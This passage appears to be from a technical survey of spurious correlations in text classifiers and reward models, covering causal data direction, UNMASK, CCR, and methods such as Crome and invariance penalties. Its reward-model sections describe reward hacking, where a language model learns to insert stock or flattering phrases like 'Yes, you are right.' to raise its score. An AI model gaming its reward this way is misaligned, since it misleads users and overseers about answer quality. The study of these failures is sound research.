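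One four-star restaurant review has sentence scores of 4.57, 4.67, 4.53, 4.20 and 1.60. The average of all five scores (3.9) is closer to the rating than the average of the peak and the end (3.1), so this review counts as causal. By this measure, 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews were causal. The evidence is indirect, since nobody asked the reviewers how they had decided on their ratings. If the rule is roughly right, though, a typical review dataset mixes both directions, and neither condition has to hold for the whole dataset. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) recommends that people who collect text data record the direction, for each example if possible.

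### What the adjustment formula means for text

The direction also determines whether backdoor adjustment has its usual meaning. In the helpfulness task, $P(y \mid do(x))$ describes a possible experiment in which we replace the review with the text x and see how readers vote. In the star-rating task, rewriting a finished review doesn't change what the critic thought of the film, so $P(y \mid do(x))$ equals $P(y)$ for every text and is useless as a prediction. The adjustment formula doesn't compute this quantity anyway. The backdoor criterion fails because the arrow from the label to the text is itself a path into X, and adjusting for confounders can't block it. Landeiro and Culotta's disclaimer of any causal reading was therefore necessary, since where people live affects what they tweet.

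The definition of a purely spurious association supplies a different justification, which doesn't involve setting the words. If the association is purely spurious, the text matters only through $X_Z^\perp$ once z is known, so

$$\sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z) = \sum_z P(y \mid x_Z^\perp, z)\,P(z)$$

The right-hand side contains only the part of the text that Z doesn't affect, so the adjusted prediction is counterfactually invariant in both causal directions. In causal data without selection, $X_Z^\perp$ is independent of Z, and the formula gives exactly $P(y \mid x_Z^\perp)$, the best invariant prediction. In anti-causal data with two labels, the probabilities can differ from the best ones, but the ranking of the texts is the same.

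This argument requires good estimates of $P(y \mid x, z)$ even for combinations of $x$ and $z$ that never occur, such as a note full of one hospital's abbreviations paired with the other hospital. A linear model with strong confounder features extrapolates to these combinations in a simple way, but a fine-tuned network might not, which may partly explain why adjustment failed with BERT.

### Should any single word predict the label?

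All of these methods depend on first deciding which attribute should not matter, and researchers disagree about how to decide. In statistics and most sciences, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal (*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, 2024). The correlation between high tides and bright nights, for example, is spurious because both depend on the moon.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a much broader definition for language. Any word can appear in a context that reverses its effect, through negation or sarcasm for instance, so they count every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. A competency problem is a task in which no single feature carries information about the label. With two labels, this means

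$$P(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every feature } x_i$$

Gardner and colleagues argue that even "amazing" should not predict a positive review when the goal is to test whether a machine understands language, because the correlation distracts from that goal. They accept that the word does predict a positive label in real reviews, and that a practical sentiment classifier can exploit this.

Human bias can be modeled as annotators rejecting some examples. Suppose positive and negative examples containing "amazing" are equally common at first, and an annotator discards a share r of the negative ones. The share of positives among the remaining examples with the word is then 1/(2 − r), which is 67% if r is one half. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this share, but it makes the bias easier to detect.

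The model also implies, under strong assumptions about independence, that edits to a biased dataset remove the correlations from the edited texts only if, for each word, they flip the label about half the time. In one set of edited BoolQ questions, the median flip rate was 43%, and almost all the single-word correlations disappeared. In a set of edited film reviews, every edit flipped the label, and the edited texts showed about as many correlations as the originals.

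Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words leaves some spurious correlations in place, and that balancing longer phrases also removes the information a model needs to learn. In their example, "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative, so each word appears once with each label. A model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing pairs of words would prevent this, but the model could then learn nothing from these four texts. They add that people need default assumptions, such as that a gift makes someone happy, because most texts leave much of their context unstated.

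*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar, whose sentences name a food and then judge it, to show that the words that are informative about a label can differ from the words that affect it. If 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive, "pizza" predicts the label, although replacing it with "sushi" would never change the label. If half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain a negation, "delicious" and "isn't delicious" are equally common. Neither the negation nor the adjective then predicts the label on its own, yet changing either one reverses it.

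Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words like "pizza", which predict the label without affecting it. A new group of reviewers may well dislike pizza, but hardly any will use "delicious" as an insult. Statistics alone can't identify words like "pizza", so someone has to supply knowledge about the task.

### Irrelevant words and necessary words

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, divide spurious features into two kinds by means of two probabilities:

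- The probability of necessity is the chance that a text's label would change if something else that fits replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would produce the label in question.

"Spielberg" scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so it is irrelevant. "Not" is often necessary, because nobody can tell whether "The differential will ___ grow" contradicts its premise without knowing the missing word. But it is not sufficient, since many sentences with "not" don't contradict their premises. Event triggers are also necessary in this sense. Joshi and colleagues argue that most of the cues studied in language tasks are of this necessary kind, for which invariance is the wrong goal.

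Researchers tested the distinction between irrelevant and necessary features on MNLI with RoBERTa. They used word overlap as the necessary feature and "!!" as the irrelevant one, adding it to hypotheses so that it usually appeared with the label "neutral". For each feature, they split the examples into two groups by that feature, balanced the labels, trained on one group and tested on the other. Models trained with or without "!!" did about equally well on both groups. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially on entailment, although overlap had not predicted the label in training. High-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different skills. The first may involve recognizing that "whole week" means "entire week", and the second may depend on background knowledge, such as that northern Canada is cold.

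Similarly, erasing "!!" from the network's internal representation hardly affected accuracy, but erasing word overlap sharply lowered accuracy on high-overlap pairs without entailment. Event detectors had also performed worse when their encoder suppressed the trigger.

Necessary features also make challenge sets harder to interpret, because changing the label while keeping the feature requires changing something else. On pairs with high word overlap but no entailment, RoBERTa scored 56% in HANS but 94% in MNLI's development data. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, so part of its difficulty is unrelated to overlap.

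A conditional penalty can be useful for a necessary word such as "not" even though full invariance to that word would be harmful. This is consistent with the MNLI experiment of Veitch and colleagues, where a penalty on negation helped. The penalty enforces $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, meaning that the prediction is independent of negation given the label. A classifier that is always right satisfies this condition however much it uses "not", because its prediction never varies among examples with the same label. The marginal condition, $f(X) \perp Z$, would rule this classifier out, because contradictions contain more negations in MNLI.

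Another option is to pull a word's influence towards its estimated causal effect instead of towards zero. *CausalSent* (2025) does this for sentiment classification. In IMDb reviews, "love" is associated with an 18.4% higher chance of a positive label, but a model that relies on this too heavily will misclassify negative reviews that contain the word. The hard part is then estimating the causal effect, which requires separating what "love" contributes from what tends to accompany it.

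## Finding trigger cues automatically and checking that a model uses them

Most of the methods so far need someone to name the cue in advance. Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK to search for cues automatically and then check whether a classifier relies on them. Classifiers that see only the hypothesis can't provide this check, because a model that reads both the premise and the hypothesis may get the same examples right by comparing the two. Román Jaimes still concludes, from a hypothesis-only classifier that reached 61.6% accuracy on SNLI, that any accuracy between guessing and this figure probably comes from spurious correlations.

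### From 625 candidates to ten patterns

UNMASK starts with 5,000 training examples, with equal numbers for each label. On MNLI, the search went as follows:

1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, read the examples in batches of 40, without labels, and proposed up to five surface patterns per batch. It described each pattern in words and wrote a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. This gave 625 patterns.
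2. Removing duplicates left 395.
3. A second model, Qwen3-32B, compared the code's output with the description, and GPT-4o rewrote faulty code. 301 patterns survived.
4. Merging patterns that had similar descriptions and applied to much the same examples left 172.
5. A statistical filter selected ten.

The filter measures the link between a pattern b and a label y by the odds ratio:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(y \mid b)\,/\,P(\text{not } y \mid b)}{P(y \mid \text{not } b)\,/\,P(\text{not } y \mid \text{not } b)}$$

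To pass the filter, a pattern must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and be statistically significant, first in 70% of the examples and then in the other 30%. The first test also corrects for the number of patterns tested. The filter then ranks the patterns that pass by the strength of their link to the label, the share of the label's examples that contain them, and how often they predict the label correctly.

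A pattern written as code can be used to search the whole training set, check whether an edit has removed the pattern, and sort examples into groups. Language models are less reliable at detecting the patterns. Qwen3-32B agreed with the code 94% of the time overall, but only 85% of the time on patterns that combine two conditions.

### Removing a pattern while keeping the label

Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on MNLI. They first checked whether, on pairs for which the pattern's usual label is wrong, the classifier chose that label more often when the pattern was present. All ten patterns passed this test for both models. But something else in those texts could explain the errors, so the next step changes the texts.

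GPT-4o rewrites each pair to remove the pattern, along with any others of the ten that it contains, without changing the true label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without knowing what it should be. For n originals $x_j$ and their edits $x'_j$, the average change in the probability of the pattern's label is

$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[p(y \mid x'_j) - p(y \mid x_j)\big]$$

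A pattern counts as confirmed if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is significant at the 1% level.

In one pair, the premise is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may be pagodas. The original hypothesis is that neither may, because "no one knows" this style. The edited hypothesis is that they "cannot" be pagodas because the style "is unknown", which still contradicts the premise. The code for detecting negation searches for "no", "never" and "can't" but not "cannot", so it counts the edited hypothesis as free of negation. Such edits make a classifier look less dependent on negation than it is.

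The table shows six of the ten patterns, with the change in BERT's probability in percentage points.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
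| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The test confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same results in three training runs. The nine are not all separate cues, since three of the ten patterns are versions of word overlap and six involve words such as "no", "never" and "always". When several patterns occurred in the same pair, GPT-4o removed them together, so the fall in probability can't be attributed to any one of them. Ravuru and Srivastava treat the fall as an upper limit on each pattern's own effect.

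They rightly say that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model uses a cue, but the last pattern in the table, which they cite as evidence, is a poor example. BERT's probability fell more for this pattern than for two of the confirmed ones, and it failed the test because there were only 27 pairs. They calculated that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of this size. The three patterns confirmed only for BERT are better evidence, especially the one in the table, where RoBERTa's probability hardly changed across 78 pairs.

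### Other reasons for the fall in probability

A reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and found five that did not clearly keep the label, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If all five changed the label, a perfect classifier that ignored every cue would still show an average drop of up to 10 points, as large as several of the measured drops. On a more lenient reading, all 50 edits kept their labels. RoBERTa's near-zero result also suggests that faulty edits don't fully explain the measured drops, because RoBERTa was tested on the same edits as BERT.

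Word overlap is harder to isolate. If an entailed hypothesis can share at most two words with its premise, GPT-4o has to paraphrase most of it, and the new pair may be harder to judge for reasons unrelated to overlap. A useful control would be to rewrite the hypothesis just as extensively but keep the shared words.

### Rebalancing without group labels

UNMASK then groups the training examples by label and by whether they contain each confirmed pattern, and takes the same number from each group. Ravuru and Srivastava used these groups with several existing training methods. The main one, Deep Feature Reweighting, comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). It is based on the finding that a normally trained network often learns both genuine and spurious features, but gives the spurious ones too much weight in its last layer. The method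 therefore keeps the rest of the network and trains a new last layer on a small, balanced dataset. People normally have to label the groups in that dataset.

Another method worked better for NLI. It combines bias-only training, which uses a simple model of the cues, with weights that give more influence to rare combinations of cue and label. Accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0% for BERT and from 74.5% to 78.6% for RoBERTa, and BERT lost at most 1.2 points on MNLI. In the three parts of HANS where the overlap rules fail, BERT's scores rose from 10% to 55%, from 1% to 19% and from 5% to 35%, so it still got most examples wrong in two of them.

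The improvement did not extend to other data. BERT's accuracy on SNLI stayed at 80%. With bias-only training but no weights, BERT scored between 23% and 30% on the three parts of ANLI, where guessing would give about 33%. Ravuru and Srivastava also used the NLI models, without further training, to classify text by sentiment and news topic, testing whether each text entails a given label. Most of the methods made the models slightly worse at this.

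CivilComments is a collection of online comments, each labelled toxic or harmless and tagged with any of eight identities it mentions, such as Muslim or female. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments is the lowest accuracy over 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of label and identity. The table compares it with worst-group accuracy on MNLI, where label and negation define the groups.

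| Training | MNLI, BERT | MNLI, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.1 | 71.3 | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| Bias-only | 71.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| Bias-only with weights | 73.2 | 77.0 | 64.7 | 61.8 |
| New last layer | 37.9 | 70.9 | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| Whole network retrained on balanced groups | 68.6 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 71.8 |

A new last layer gave the best result on CivilComments and the worst on MNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the MNLI cues are spread over three labels in a way that one layer can't correct, whereas identity terms are mostly tied to the toxic label. Choosing the right method for a new task therefore requires a challenge set or examples with group labels, even though UNMASK is meant to make such labels unnecessary.

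### How much the discovered groups contribute

On CivilComments, the ten patterns included terms for six of the eight identities, all except male and female, although UNMASK was not given the identity labels. With automatic groups and a new last layer, BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. In the original study of Deep Feature Reweighting, which used hand-labelled groups, it rose from 55.6% to 70.1%. Automatic groups gave a slightly higher score but a smaller gain, 12.9 points instead of 14.5. Average accuracy also fell less, by 1.6 points instead of 4.9.

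Some of this gain may come from balancing the labels rather than the cues. Only 11% of the training comments are toxic, and equal groups make the two labels equally common. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, trained a new last layer on data with balanced labels and no group information. They used a version of CivilComments with four groups, defined by toxicity and whether the comment mentions any identity. Worst-group accuracy was 80.4%, almost the same as the 81.8% with hand-labelled groups. Ordinary training on balanced labels gave 61.4%. These scores aren't comparable with those for 16 groups, but UNMASK should be compared with last-layer retraining on balanced labels.

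Ravuru and Srivastava did compare UNMASK with simpler ways of finding patterns, using the same new-last-layer training:

| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy, BERT |
|---|---|
| The ten words most closely tied to a label | 64.8 ± 6.9 |
| Single words, after the statistical filter | 68.2 ± 0.9 |
| GPT-4o's proposals without the filter | 65.1 ± 4.2 |
| UNMASK | 71.8 ± 1.9 |

The first list contains only insults and no identity terms, yet it raised accuracy by almost 6 points. UNMASK's patterns added 7 more. With bias-only training, the list of insults did better, scoring 69.3% compared with 66.0% for UNMASK. Compared with the simpler methods, UNMASK on average made BERT more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities and less accurate on toxic ones, so BERT raised fewer false alarms but missed more abuse.

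It is also unclear how much the causal check contributes to these gains. When GPT-4o removed patterns jointly, the check confirmed all ten for both BERT and RoBERTa. A stricter test, which removes one pattern and leaves the others in place, excluded only interjections, and only for BERT. Without interjections, BERT scored 71.8% instead of 70.7%. This 1.2-point difference (before rounding) is smaller than the spread between training runs, which was 1.9 points with nine patterns and 2.8 with ten. RoBERTa did slightly better with all ten.

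### Sentiment words and insults

The check confirmed none of the patterns found in sentiment data. The filter again chose ten patterns each for IMDb and SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, all of them lists of words such as "terrible" or "excellent". Thirteen of the 20 occurred often enough to test, and removing them lowered the probability by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this because sentiment words are what the task measures.

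However, a classifier can use a word and still pass this test. An edit that keeps a review negative must leave or add other signs of a negative opinion, so a small change shows only that the classifier doesn't need "terrible" when those signs are present. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" are as relevant to toxicity as "terrible" is to sentiment, yet removing them, along with any other patterns present, lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, the largest change of all. The test therefore measures how much a classifier depends on a pattern, but a person still has to judge whether it should depend on that pattern.

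UNMASK's definition of a spurious correlation includes any attribute that changes the probability of a label, so it also doesn't separate spurious cues from genuine ones. Genre words such as "horror", which misled classifiers in earlier studies of IMDb, resemble "pizza" in Eisenstein's example because they predict the label without affecting it. None of them made the top ten, because the ranking favours strong and common associations, and sentiment words displaced the weaker cues that most needed testing.

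Rebalancing on unconfirmed sentiment patterns helped little. In a single training run, BERT with a new last layer stayed at 92% accuracy on IMDb, gained 1.2 points on SST-2, and lost 0.8 points on Yelp and 3.7 on tweets. This is some evidence that the check can prevent unnecessary corrections.

### Patterns in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score language models' answers. For each prompt, the benchmark contains a chosen answer and rejected ones. UNMASK searched each of the benchmark's six parts separately for patterns that distinguish chosen from rejected answers.

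| Part | Pattern in the answer | More often | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Over 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | An apology | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Maths | An offer to help solve the problem "step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |

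In the sixth part, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidates was significant.

The researchers tested no reward model, so these patterns are only known to be cues in the data. Some may not be spurious, since an apology usually introduces a refusal, and refusing is often the right answer to a dangerous request. Contrary to the usual concern about length, a reward model that favours long answers would lose points on the first part of this benchmark, where most of the long answers are the rejected ones.

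UNMASK is also limited to patterns that fit into a line of code, so it is likely to miss a topic, a tone or a writing style.

### A classifier that never names the cue

The Causally Calibrated Robust Classifier (CCR) doesn't need to describe a cue, so a style is no harder for it in principle than a word. Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, present it as a method that needs no group labels for training. An earlier version of the paper was called *Towards Robust Text Classification* (2024). Like Deep Feature Reweighting, CCR retrains only the last layer:

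1. Fine-tune BERT with a final set of 128 or 150 hidden features, and penalise correlations between them, so that genuine and spurious information is more likely to end up in different features.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer. Retrain that layer with a weight for each example and a second penalty that is supposed to favour causal features.

The weights come from inverse propensity weighting. The propensity is the probability $P(s \mid y)$ that an example with label y has the cue value s, and with K possible values the ideal weight is

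$$w(y, s) = \frac{1}{K\,P(s \mid y)}$$

In the MNLI training data, 1,521 of the 68,897 entailed pairs (2.2%) contain a negation. With K = 2, each of these pairs gets a weight of about 22.6, and the other entailed pairs get 0.51. Among contradictions, 16% contain a negation, and the weights are 3.1 for those pairs and 0.60 for the rest. After weighting, pairs with a negation make up half of each label's total weight, so negation no longer predicts the label. The reweighting of hospital notes uses P(s) instead of 1/K, which also removes the correlation but leaves the cue as common as before.

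CCR is not given s, so it uses the first-stage model's mistakes. Within each label, it treats the examples the model gets right as the common group and those it gets wrong as the rare one. If the model classifies 950 of a label's 1,000 examples correctly, each of the 50 mistakes gets 19 times the weight of a correct example. This works if the mistakes are mostly examples where the cue points to the wrong label, but they can also be examples that are mislabelled or hard to classify.

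LaBonte and colleagues' results suggest that the assumption holds on some datasets and not on others. They adjusted a model's last layer on a small selection of examples. On MNLI, worst-group accuracy was 72.2% with misclassified examples and 65.0% with random ones. On their version of CivilComments, random examples did better, at 80.5%, compared with 62.7% for misclassified ones.

### Necessary and sufficient features

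The second penalty builds on the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, which Joshi and colleagues used to sort spurious features. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study both for any cause x and outcome y. The probability that x is both necessary and sufficient (PNS), so that y would happen with x but not without it, has a lower bound that an experiment can measure:

$$\text{PNS} \ge \max\big(0,\; P(y \mid do(x)) - P(y \mid do(\text{not } x))\big)$$

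If y has a probability of 90% with x and 30% without it, x is necessary and sufficient in at least 60% of cases.

CCR applies this idea to each hidden feature by setting the feature to zero, recomputing the prediction, and comparing the probability of the correct label before and after. The training loss rewards a high bound for every feature.

However, Zhou and Zhu's printed formula subtracts the probability of any *other* label without the feature, rather than that of the same label. In the example, this gives 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 instead of 0.6. For a useless feature, whose removal leaves the probability at 90%, it gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although the correct bound is 0. This may be a misprint. If the code follows the printed formula, training rewards the classifier for predicting correctly whichever feature is missing. That could make the classifier more robust by spreading its reliance over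 many features, but it would not select necessary ones.

Even the correct bound has a weakness here, because it uses the classifier's own probabilities. Joshi and colleagues test whether a word is necessary for a text's true label, and UNMASK's edits are at least meant to keep the true label fixed. CCR tests whether a hidden feature is necessary for the prediction, so if a classifier relies on negation to recognise contradictions, the feature that encodes negation will look necessary. CCR therefore depends on the weights to separate genuine features from spurious ones, and the weights depend on what the mistakes have in common.

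### Results on four tasks

Zhou and Zhu tested CCR on CivilComments, MNLI and two datasets with artificial cues. In the Yelp data, a program had rewritten most negative reviews in the style of Hemingway and most positive ones in the style of Shakespeare. In the beer data, the task is to predict the rating for palate. Reviews with a low rating usually contain an irrelevant comment about appearance, and those with a high rating usually contain an irrelevant comment about aroma. The table gives BERT's worst-group accuracy in percent.

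| Method | CivilComments | MNLI | Yelp | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 57.4 | 67.9 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 69.3 | 72.6 | 85.8 | 90.0 |
| Automatic Feature Reweighting | 68.7 | 73.4 | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| CCR | 70.7 | 75.2 | 88.7 | 93.0 |
| New last layer, hand-labelled groups | 70.1 | 74.7 | – | – |

Just Train Twice and Automatic Feature Reweighting also give more weight to examples that a first model handles badly. CCR beat both on every task by 1.0 to 2.9 points. Compared with plain training, its average accuracy was 2.6 points lower on CivilComments and 1.7 points lower on MNLI, but hardly changed on the other two tasks.

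The leads are small for an experiment with one training run per dataset. On the first two tasks, the other methods' scores come from an earlier paper. Zhou and Zhu describe CivilComments as having four groups, but the 70.1% for hand-labelled groups is the lowest score across 16 groups. If they tested on four, the comparison is unfair to the other methods, because LaBonte and colleagues got 81.8% with hand-labelled groups on the four-group version.

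Zhou and Zhu also tested CCR's components separately on Yelp. Penalising correlations between features raised worst-group accuracy from 85.0% to 86.6%. Adding either the weights or the causal penalty raised it to 87.0%, and adding both raised it to 88.7%. The scores are consistent with a worst group of roughly 235 reviews, so adding the causal penalty to the weights means about four more reviews are classified correctly. CCR scored 89.2% when it used the weights from Automatic Feature Reweighting instead of its own, so its way of estimating propensities has no clear advantage.

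CCR also has settings to choose, and the best values ranged from 0.1 to 3 for the strength of the causal penalty and from 0.003 to 0.2 for the learning rate. Researchers usually choose such settings by worst-group accuracy on validation examples with group labels, which again requires someone to know the cue.

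## Reward models: length, format and other cues in preference data

A reward model is a classifier that scores how much people would like an answer to a given prompt. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked, and then use its scores to train a language model. Preference data contain trigger cues too, as UNMASK's search of RewardBench2 showed. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used about 700,000 pairs from eight sources, and the preferred answer was longer in around 60% of them.

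Many reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

Training a reward model minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $r$ the score and $\sigma$ the logistic function. This is ordinary logistic regression on pairs, so the model picks up cues such as length just as other classifiers do.

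### How training amplifies a cue

A toxicity classifier scores comments that other people wrote. A language model in training writes the answers that the reward model scores, so it can learn to put a cue into every answer. Training usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best solution to this problem is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

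Suppose an opening phrase such as "Sure, here is the response:" adds 0.5 to an answer's score. Between two otherwise equal answers, the reward model gives the one with the phrase a 62% chance of being preferred, which is a small error for a classifier. But if β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e^5$, or about 148. A language model that used the phrase in 5% of its answers would use it in 89% after training.

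Researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs that the reward model has ranked. It can also happen without training, in best-of-N selection, where the reward model is used to pick the best of N answers. If 5% of answers contain the phrase, 96% of sets of 64 answers contain it at least once.

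### Answers to other people's questions

Liu and colleagues assume that a preference depends on how well each answer fits the prompt and on artefacts, such as length or bold type, that don't depend on the prompt. They weaken the artefacts by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts:

1. Shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt has its own two answers and four answers from elsewhere.
2. Pair each of its own answers with each of the other four, and label its own answer as the winner. This gives eight pairs.
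3. Pair the four other answers with each other and label every pair a tie. This gives six pairs.
4. Run a standard reward model on a random half of the new pairs, and keep those for which its probability is wrong by at least 0.2.
5. Train a new reward model on the kept pairs and the original ones, 2.4 million in total.

In the added pairs, a long answer to the wrong question loses even to a short answer that fits the prompt. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that adding these pairs removes the causal influence of artefacts on the label. However, a reward model could still give the higher score to the answer that fits the prompt and, if both fit, to the longer one. This rule agrees with every added pair and with about 60% of the original ones.

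On RewardBench, an earlier benchmark of answer pairs with known winners, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%, perhaps because relevance doesn't help distinguish correct from wrong solutions to the same problem.

Liu and colleagues also used DPO to train language models on the rewards. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language-model judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's, and a second version of the score corrects for length. ODIN, the method in the second row, removes only the effect of length from the reward.

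| Reward model used in training | Win rate, length-controlled | Win rate, raw | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| With swapped answers | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| With swapped answers, no ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

The language model improved, mostly by becoming less wordy. ODIN achieved over three quarters of the length-controlled gain, and the raw win rate rose by only 2 points. The ties made almost no difference. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations out of 10, the score rose from 7.3 to 8.3, about the same as with ODIN.

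### Editing the attributes that matter

Swapped answers mostly teach relevance. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add pairs of relevant answers that differ in quality. Their method, Crome, asks a language model which attributes make an answer good, such as accuracy or clarity. The language model then rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse, and the better version wins. To weaken other cues, Crome attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. With Δ as the difference between two scores, the loss is

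$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}}\log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

A tie costs 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 1.13 if they differ by 2. (The printed formula has an extra minus sign that would reward large differences, presumably a misprint.)

Srivastava and colleagues trained all three methods on the same preference dataset. The table shows their percentage accuracy on RewardBench, with Gemma-2-9B as the base model and both answers as input.

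| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 81.2 |
| With swapped answers | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 82.5 |
| Crome | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 87.8 |

This time, swapped answers lowered accuracy on safety and raised it on reasoning. Liu and colleagues found the reverse, so the effect on a category seems to depend on the training data.

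Part of Crome's lead may come from the language model that writes the edits. Crome beat swapped answers by an average of 5.3 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.6 points with Gemma-3-27B, an open model. A stronger model's edits may add information about accuracy and safety that the original preferences don't contain.

A reward model trained with ties on unrelated questions, like one trained with swapped answers, can still prefer the longer of two relevant answers. Srivastava and colleagues also tried rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style, and labelling that pair a tie. These pairs do contradict a preference for longer answers. They gave the best results on reWordBench, which alters texts without changing their meaning, while ties on unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. This comparison, like the reWordBench gains in general, covers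 only reward benchmarks.

The 2025 study used Crome to choose among answers and did not train a language model on its rewards. When Crome and the standard reward model each chose the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better for 45% of prompts and the standard model's choice better for 22%, with ties for the rest. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test that used three rounds of DPO. The length-controlled win rate was 59.9% with Crome and 52.4% with the standard reward model.

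*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) instead uses counterfactual pairs that target specific known biases, partly because general pairs can lack variety, as Joshi and He had found.

### Penalising the link between reward and cue

It is hard to write a 50-word version of a 100-word answer that is otherwise the same. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, therefore apply the invariance penalty of Veitch and colleagues to rewards. They sort answers into M bins by the value of the cue, such as length, and add the distances between the bins' reward distributions to the usual loss:

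$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + \lambda\sum_{m,m'}\text{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\,P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

This is the marginal penalty, which Wang and colleagues derive from a graph in which the text causes the preference. They also tested the conditional penalty, with "preferred" and "rejected" as the labels.

In one experiment, "Yes, you are right." was added to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. After PPO with the standard reward model, 93% of test prompts had the phrase in all 50 sampled answers. The marginal penalty lowered this to 63% and the conditional penalty to 20%. The invariance theorem offers an explanation for the difference, since under it the conditional penalty is the appropriate one when the label affects whether the phrase appears, as it did here. The experiment is weaker evidence about flattery, because the user in each prompt had suggested the correct answer.

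Wang and colleagues also trained language models to classify reviews, using data where every positive review mentioned a certain concept, such as food. The table gives accuracy on test reviews that mention the concept, averaged over three concepts per dataset.

| Reward model | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.1% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| Marginal penalty | 97.7% | 88.0% | 65.3% |
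| Conditional penalty | 98.6% | 57.6% | 82.4% |

The true labels make this an independent check, but neither penalty helped on every one of the three datasets. The standard results are suspiciously low for such an easy task. Accuracy was 38% in one Amazon test without the concept. Lamparth and colleagues note that a failed training run could explain such scores.

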